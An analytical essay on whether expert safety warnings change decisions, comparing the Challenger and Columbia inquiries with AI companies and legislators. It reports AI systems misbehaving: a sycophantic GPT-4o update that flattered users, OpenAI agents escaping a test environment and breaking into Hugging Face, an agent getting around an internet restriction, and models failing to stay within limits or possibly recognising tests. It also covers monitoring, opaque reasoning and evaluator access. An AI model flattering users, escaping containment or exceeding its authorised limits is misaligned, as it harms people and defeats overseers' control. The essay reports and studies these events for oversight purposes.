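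Even a full count of changed decisions would be hard to interpret. A panel that rejects nearly every dissent might be defending the agency, or it might see mainly weak objections because managers have already accepted the good ones informally. Independent experts could help determine which by reviewing a random sample of the rejected dissents.

### Disasters are a biased sample

Inquiries investigate disasters, so they rarely cover warnings that managers heeded or that proved harmless to ignore. Their reports therefore make experts look more reliable, and managers more stubborn, than they generally are.

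Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, five of which would end in disaster. Managers postpone 60 until the problem is fixed and go ahead with the other 40. If the dangerous launches are spread evenly, the managers prevent three disasters and fail to prevent two. Investigators will study only those two, and in both, managers overruled engineers who were right. Someone who read every inquiry report would not learn that the managers usually listened, or that 95 of the 100 launches would have gone well without a delay.

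The shuttle program shows how a sound warning can look wrong. After the August 1985 briefing at headquarters, NASA flew five more missions safely before it lost Challenger. An engineer who had demanded a halt that August would have seemed mistaken after each of those five flights. A successful launch doesn't disprove a warning that it had a 5% chance of disaster, but a manager who has heard several such warnings will understandably begin to discount them.

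The record of whistleblowing has the same bias. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's whistleblower programme received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. The awards don't correspond exactly to that year's tips, since an award can follow a tip from years earlier and a useful tip doesn't always lead to an award. Still, for every famous whistleblower, there must be many others whose reports were mistaken, trivial or ignored.

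Challenger and Columbia are good evidence of how a warning can get lost between an engineer and a decision maker, but not of how often this happens. They also don't show that an executive should obey every expert who objects.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The shuttle engineers had advantages that AI safety experts often lack. They had a physical mechanism, which Boisjoly explained by comparing sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. They also opposed one particular launch and could name a condition for approving it. In their first call to Marshall, they thought a delay until noon or the afternoon might be enough.

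A researcher who suspects that a model recognises its tests can't name a condition that would make its release safe, as an engineer might name a minimum temperature for a launch. Finding out what she needs to know could take months. She may also have no single moment at which to object, because staff may already be using the model inside the company and the public release may come in stages. Thiokol's engineers could describe a mechanism, show photographs and ask for only a short delay, and they still failed to persuade their managers. An expert who can point only to missing evidence will probably find it harder.

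Other differences favour AI companies. They can run thousands of tests before a release, while NASA had only 24 earlier flights to learn from. They can often fix or withdraw a model after release, provided they haven't let others download it. But a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and an O-ring cannot do this. Thiokol's engineers could debate whether a ground firing was harsher than a real launch without that complication.

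How the objection disappeared depends much less on the technology. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at about seven in the evening that some people at Thiokol were worried about the seals in the cold. At five the next morning, Reinartz told him that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Lucas saw a launch recommendation signed by a Thiokol manager. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the company's engineers opposed the launch. A release memo to an AI company's chief executive could show the experts' original recommendation next to the final one, with the reason for the change and the names of those who still disagree.

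## What happened when experts advised AI companies to hold back

The record on AI companies is much sparser than the one the shuttle commissions left, and consists mainly of the companies' own posts, interviews with people who have left, and a lawsuit that has not reached trial. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, which has made more public mistakes than many rivals and has also published more about its mistakes.

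### Testers who felt that something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some expert testers who tried it before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none measured what bothered the testers, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

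The good results should have done little to ease this worry. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 6 bad ones and 9 good ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 40% chance of a problem, up from 10%. Users' approval in a trial can lower that figure only if they are less likely to approve of a bad update than a good one. People tend to enjoy flattery, so their approval offered no reassurance about this kind of problem.

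*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the launch, which it describes as the wrong call. The account is believable because a company has little reason to invent a warning it overruled. But it only summarises what the testers said, so readers can't tell whether anyone advised against the launch or just mentioned a doubt. The testers' unease had not been enough to make OpenAI change its launch policy, but after the public failure it promised that behaviour problems could block future launches even when the measurements looked good.

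### The objection to "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she had objected to the launch of "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual content. The company denies that her objection was the reason and accuses her of discrimination, which she denies. Public information about the case is limited.

Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove the employee's dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will take a lesson from that. They are campaigning for a stronger whistleblower law and rely on the Wall Street Journal for the facts. Nobody has shown that commercial pressure for a popular new feature played a part in her dismissal, though such pressure is easy to imagine. It would help to know when her colleague made the discrimination complaint, because if it came before she objected to the launch, it would be harder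 to explain as a reprisal.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has said it realised this only after Hugging Face reported the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November.

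The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaping agents in the preceding weeks and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI could have ignored the signs only if somebody had noticed them. If the case goes to trial, internal messages may show whether any expert advised stopping.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has yet ruled on these allegations. It adds that the complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

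After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares the newest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

A broader pause followed in September, covering training, testing and other work in which the most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed the pause to an agent that got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

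In both months, OpenAI stopped because its isolation and monitoring had already failed. The pauses are therefore poor evidence that executives follow advice, although experts may have influenced how long the pauses lasted. Restarting depends more on expert judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the repairs are good enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control of such decisions when the company restructured, and is therefore accountable for how quickly training resumed. If so, an expert who wanted a longer pause should have argued for it to the nonprofit's board as well as to the chief executive.

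Outside researchers probably had more influence on the investigation. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had publicly urged one. OpenAI agreed to work with METR, which hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, describes a disagreement about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

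The three investigators first got two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An executive reading their report would need to know that its limits came partly from the time OpenAI allowed.

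### GPT-6 Astra and the model after it

While dealing with the incident, OpenAI was also preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model. Reuters reported that the company had stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

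The advice went through OpenAI's normal channel, from an internal report to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the leadership. OpenAI's safety framework had already linked the Critical level to stronger safeguards, so the experts only had to show that they couldn't rule out that level. They didn't also have to persuade an executive that it mattered.

The release depended on whether the new safeguards were good enough, and the framework didn't settle that question. The release began only 27 days after OpenAI's first public statement. The public knows these steps from OpenAI's own account, which doesn't show how close the decision was or how strongly anyone argued for waiting.

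On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The testers could report a failure they had seen, which is easier to act on than a gap in the evidence.

This may be the clearest case of internal safety findings stopping a release. But the news came eight days after the September incident, in which an agent overstepped its limits during training. OpenAI could also sell Astra in the meantime, so the delay probably cost it less than it would have cost a company with no new model. The account depends on the newspaper's description of private tests, and outsiders can't check how bad the results were or who recommended the delay.

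### Three researchers who wanted readable models

Astra's other important limit, that its reasoning was harder to monitor, had no High or Critical rating, so experts who wanted the company to act on it had to argue for action. Korbak and two other OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were among those who did.

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, with Wang and leaders from several AI companies among its co-authors. They argued that developers should preserve this way of seeing how a model makes decisions. Balesni warned that companies might make AI systems "much better at thinking inside their heads".

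In the summer of 2026, workers at several companies were discussing more opaque designs. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid them, and Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some of his colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

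The researchers proposed that companies make the commitment together, because a company that is alone in avoiding opaque designs risks falling behind if those designs are more capable. These designs are also among a company's most valuable secrets, so the researchers were seeking an agreement on a subject that their employer had strong reasons not to discuss with outsiders.

### The leak investigation

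On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also warned against a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak.

According to Hindustan Times, the security team then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. About a week later, the newspaper reports, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

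The news came out on 1 October. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They and OpenAI have described the reasons as follows:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Nobody had approved the use of Signal, but it was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
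| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had leaked nothing and had removed sensitive details | The same |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

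### The letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists these as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

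OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They agreed with the letter that keeping models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

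OpenAI's account is plausible. A researcher with permission to discuss safety with an outsider may still go beyond that permission, and an investigator can't check this if the messages have disappeared. The company had also published the evidence that Astra was harder to monitor, so it was not trying to suppress the subject altogether. It may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, since publishing the accusations could harm the researchers or reveal the information it wanted to protect.

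The researchers' account is plausible too. Korbak's duties included talking to METR, and he had argued for giving it more access. OpenAI says that Signal was not the only reason and that Wang's access to the e-mail was not itself a problem. But it hasn't publicly given the main reason, so outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was proportionate.

Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have punished them more harshly than it would have punished less troublesome employees. The company's records of similar breaches would be the best evidence. If staff who never questioned its plans also lost their jobs for unapproved messages, the case for retaliation would be much weaker. The best-known precedent doesn't settle the question. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak, according to The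 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Later statements have not resolved the dispute. OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni first wrote that he believed OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but later said part of him hoped the dismissals were only the result of a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

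The dismissals could discourage candid advice even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and the public has only his account of what they said. But the clear rules he requested on how staff may talk to auditors would also help OpenAI, because they would make it easier to tell a real leak from an honest misunderstanding.

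### From outside testers to embedded evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. Outside assessors may have blind spots too if they have only brief access to a model. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra before its release. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

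An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can look at how staff train, test and monitor a model. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person. The two could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort on devices that never left the building.

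The evaluators found several weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether an omission was minor or major, so OpenAI could withhold a serious finding without their knowing, as companies can in the disclosure models.

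In September, Anthropic pledged to give evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since offered quite different terms.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), quoting the company's announcement, reports that staff may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, confidential legal advice and details of Anthropic's model architecture.

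METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories that they defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. If Anthropic required METR to remove evidence of a serious problem, readers would at least know that something was missing and whether METR objected.

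These terms came out of a negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR published its own proposal for such assessments one day before the announcement, too late to have influenced the deal, but it had probably made similar requests in the talks.

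Not every evaluator at Anthropic has these rights. The company is developing three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level.

Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes, while METR depends on Anthropic for its access and can mostly only publish what it finds. Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about companies choosing their own evaluators.

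The exclusion of architecture is a problem for anyone who shares the three OpenAI researchers' concerns. METR may be able to measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, but without seeing the design, it will have more trouble explaining why monitoring has become harder or predicting whether the next model will be even harder to monitor.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that its first group would be Apollo, METR and two research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the programme to the promise of independent assessments it had made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

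The AI newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. They differ considerably between the assessors:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal systems and conversations with staff, much as the company's own risk teams have | No customer data, confidential legal advice or model architecture | The public, without a company veto but with narrow redactions |
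| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and selected staff | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons | The public, in two reports, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | The first phase covers one run | OpenAI, and the public after redaction |
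| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, test results, safety documents and researchers | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | OpenAI, and the public after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", without much public detail | The public terms are vague | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

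The assessments are much more thorough than most earlier outside tests. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the team that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI and Transluce both want a follow-up in early 2027 that would also cover how test results affect release decisions, which would be useful to anyone studying the influence of advice.

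But the assessors have far less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A nervous researcher with doubts about a safeguard is unlikely to approach an assessor under that rule.

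OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. It also has a procedure called attestation for information that assessors pick up in conversation.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent evidence, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This protects OpenAI from rumours and still lets readers know that something is missing, though they can't know whether it was serious.

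Korbak called Altman's original promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer. Both men have a dispute with the company, and Mother Jones, which made similar criticisms, disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Their main point still matches the published terms, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

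thezvi welcomed the programme while concluding that it did not meet Altman's pledge, and noticed that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. At Anthropic, METR can publish assessments of the company's practices. A chief executive who wants to know whether the safety team's advice survives the route to his desk would learn more from that kind of assessment than from another test of the model.

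### Advice, tests and incidents

OpenAI's decisions varied with what the experts could show. The GPT-4o testers could only say that they felt uneasy, and the company launched the update. The researchers who wanted readable models had an argument, and the company agreed with it in general terms. It made larger sacrifices when tests had found a dangerous ability or a failure, as with the two Astra models, or when agents had already caused an incident. The effects of tests and incidents are hard to separate, because both Astra decisions came after the Hugging Face incident, when executives had fresh reasons to take a bad result seriously.

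As with accident inquiries, the sample probably makes advice look weaker than it is, because when a safety lead privately persuades an executive to delay a model for two weeks, news outlets rarely report it. The table applies the four questions about influence to the decisions that became public, starting with those that followed advice alone.

| Decision | What it followed | Did advice come first? | Did the company cite it? | What else could explain the decision? | Closest comparison |
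|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching the GPT-4o update | Advice alone | Yes | Yes, as a warning it had overruled | Good test results and a popular user trial | The withdrawal three days later, after the problem had become public |
| Dismissing the executive who opposed adult mode | Advice, then a disputed discrimination claim | Yes, by weeks | No, it denies a link | The alleged discrimination | No similar discrimination case is public |
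| Agreeing that models should stay monitorable | Advice, then public dismissals | Yes, by months | Yes, it agreed with the researchers' letter | OpenAI's existing research on monitoring, and bad publicity | Astra's hacking ability, where a rating triggered safeguards |
| Dismissing Wang, Korbak and Balesni | A suspected leak | Yes, by months | No, it denies a link | Broken rules on sensitive information | Aschenbrenner's dismissal over a disputed leak in 2024 |
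| Restricting GPT-6 Astra | Test results, weeks after an incident | Yes | Yes | The safety framework and the Hugging Face incident | GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated below Critical |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results, days after an incident | Yes, if the reported tests led to a recommendation | The press report cited the tests | The September incident, and having Astra to sell | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with restrictions |
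| Pausing training in August and September | Incidents | Unknown | It cited the incidents | The incidents themselves | The weeks before July's attack, when California alleges that OpenAI carried on despite warning signs |
| Admitting embedded evaluators at OpenAI | An incident and a rival's pledge | Yes, outside researchers had asked for access | Partly, it cited its work with outside evaluators | Competition with Anthropic and the White House Accord | Anthropic, which gave METR broader access |

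## What happened when experts warned legislators

An expert who wants a law has to persuade a majority of legislators, usually in two chambers, and then a governor or president who can veto it, while a safety team inside a company may have to persuade only one executive. The expert can brief legislators in private, answer a formal request for advice, warn the public or testify at a hearing. By early December 2026, these channels had led to many bills and a few state laws, but no federal safety law for the most capable models.

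### Seventy briefings in Britain

The fullest account of private briefings comes from an advocate, García Martínez, who briefed lawmakers for the campaign group ControlAI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes her meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff only.

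She first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but found that writing to the others worked better than she had expected if she kept writing. The meetings lasted about 45 minutes. She opened them by showing a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction, rather than making the claim herself, and let the parliamentarian read the list of signatories, which included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. Then she explained how developers train models and asked the parliamentarian to publicly support ControlAI's campaign.

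One in three lawmakers, which would be about two dozen people, agreed to acknowledge an extinction risk and call for regulation of the most advanced systems. Others had told her at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. She trusts this figure more than the compliments she received, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasn't useful.

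The figure covers only people who accepted a meeting, and García Martínez doesn't say how many parliamentarians ControlAI approached. If it had approached 700 to get 70 meetings, two dozen signatures would be about 3% of that group. She also had no comparison group. She wants much more than the signatories endorsed. In replies to readers on the forum LessWrong, where she posted the essay as leticiagarcia (2025), she described a licensing system for training large models and a regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

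Her notes on what lawmakers believed beforehand are probably more reliable, since they don't make her campaign look good. She estimates that 80–85% knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots. One said that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for". Others assumed that an engineer must have programmed whatever a model does. Someone who believes this will take "we can't guarantee how it behaves" as an admission of careless work, when the expert means that nobody programmed the behaviour.

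A list of famous names helps with some of this, and it gives a busy politician something to repeat to colleagues. But it doesn't explain why a clean test result proves so little. A parliamentarian who signed because Hinton had signed may have trouble answering a company that presents good test results the following week.

Hinton gave members of the US Congress a closed briefing in September 2026. García Martínez found that members valued being able to ask basic questions in closed sessions without embarrassment. But these sessions leave outsiders with no transcript to compare with later votes.

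### The view from the minister's desk

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has imagined such a meeting from the politician's side. A senior official starts the day thinking about a war, a trade dispute and several terrorist plots. Then an earnest young researcher tells him that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone may die unless he makes it his priority. Clark takes the warning seriously, but thinks people who give it often don't realise how strange they sound.

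Suppose the official believes the researcher and passes a law. If the law works, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't happen, and most voters never learn that it might have. When he asks the researcher whether the law helped, she tells him that it gained a little time and that the danger has grown since. He has used up political capital without getting public credit or a clear sign that he was right. In Morris's model, an adviser who gets a company to delay faces much the same problem, because the delay hides the evidence that would have justified it.

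A warning about what can't be guaranteed is easier to act on when it comes with a task that somebody can finish and check. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (Lederer, 2023) reports that Clark told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI that the few companies leading the field could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems that people don't yet understand. He then asked governments to work on ways of testing for capabilities, misuse and flaws, which they can do without first deciding whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

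### California asks for a report

California's governor commissioned expert advice after vetoing SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that it would hurt academic research and smaller developers.

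Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, so it could miss a small model put to a dangerous use and give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on evidence. He asked Li to lead a state advisory group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

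*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, after a draft in March. It took no position on any bill. SB 53 was then a short bill about whistleblowers and public computing. In July, Wiener expanded it to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
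| Openness | Publish a redacted safety plan | Publish more about safety practices and tests | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit | Outside assessment, with legal protection for researchers who test in good faith | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part. No audit and no such protection |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | A government system for incident reports | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
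| Which models | Over 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in training costs | Don't rely on computing power alone, and keep thresholds up to date | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million, and a yearly review of the definitions |
| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk, and a way to shut the model down | Not among its recommendations | Neither requirement |

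The expert report also recommended protecting whistleblowers, and SB 53 does so for some employees.

This is the strongest case among legislators by the four questions on influence. The advice came before the July amendments, and both Wiener and Newsom cited it. The case also has an unusually close comparison. One year earlier, Wiener had sent Newsom a bill about the same companies without such a report, and Newsom vetoed it.

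However, the two bills differed in content, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of asking for less. Newsom might have signed a bill like SB 53 in 2024. His main stated objection to SB 1047 was its reliance on model size, but SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test that exempts small companies from most of its duties. It dropped the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the veto message implied.

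Newsom also chose the advisers, one of whom had opposed the first bill. Their advice could still be honest, and it drew on a wide literature. But a group that knows which bill its sponsor has just rejected may favour proposals he can accept, as the agents do in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model. Legislators weakened even the recommendation of outside assessment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but they removed that requirement before the final vote.

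SB 53 requires large developers to describe their precautions truthfully and follow them, but not to show that a model is safe. Experts who think nobody can yet show that may see these requirements as the most a law can honestly demand, though others would conclude that developers should delay their models.

### A resignation in September

No one had commissioned Jacob Coxon's warning, and he had no public profile until he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a series of posts on X. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly endorsed the warning. A colleague's endorsement is useful to a legislator because it makes the warning harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's complaint.

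Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him, and an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also addressed the subject. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one working week left before its break for the midterm elections. President Trump wrote the next day that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax".

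Several of the bills in the news that month can't be credited to Coxon because they came before Coxon resigned. Two of the main House bills date from 23 July, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September. The sponsors of another bill, on AI agents, cited the Hugging Face break-in as their reason.

Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can't explain everything in the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, but it grew out of a draft they had released on 4 June, more than a month before the attack. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the draft already required safety testing and independent audits.

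Coxon's resignation probably had more influence on who was paying attention. It drew statements from chief executives and made him a witness politicians wanted. The warnings reporters quoted were forecasts and judgements about the companies, and included no new test result that a legislator could examine. They differed from similar warnings because he had just given up his job, and a sceptic who ignores campaigners may still want to know why he resigned.

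### Three years of testimony

American legislators heard from experts well before Coxon. In May 2023, Gary Marcus of New York University told a Senate panel that AI was creating a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, wide deployment, weak regulation and inherently unreliable systems (The Nation Thailand, *We are facing a perfect storm*, 2023). At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery said that the systems were "within our control today". Altman suggested that the US consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models.

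That September, Senator Chuck Schumer brought company leaders and civil society groups together with more than 60 senators. Everyone raised a hand when he asked whether the federal government should oversee AI, according to CNN's *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*. Senator Maria Cantwell noticed that they engaged much less with harder questions, such as whether to create a new agency.

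A year later, a Senate subcommittee heard four witnesses who knew the industry, including William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records Senator Richard Blumenthal recalling that Altman had sat in his office and promised safeguards of every kind. Blumenthal had brought in insiders to find out whether those promises could be relied on.

In autumn 2025, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the tests would examine how likely a model is to cause "adverse AI incidents", including a loss of control. The insiders testified before the bill was introduced, but the two senators already had a draft framework by then. As with the GAO's test of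 chatbots for Senator Hassan, the experts gave material to politicians who were already looking for it.

### New York, 5 October 2026

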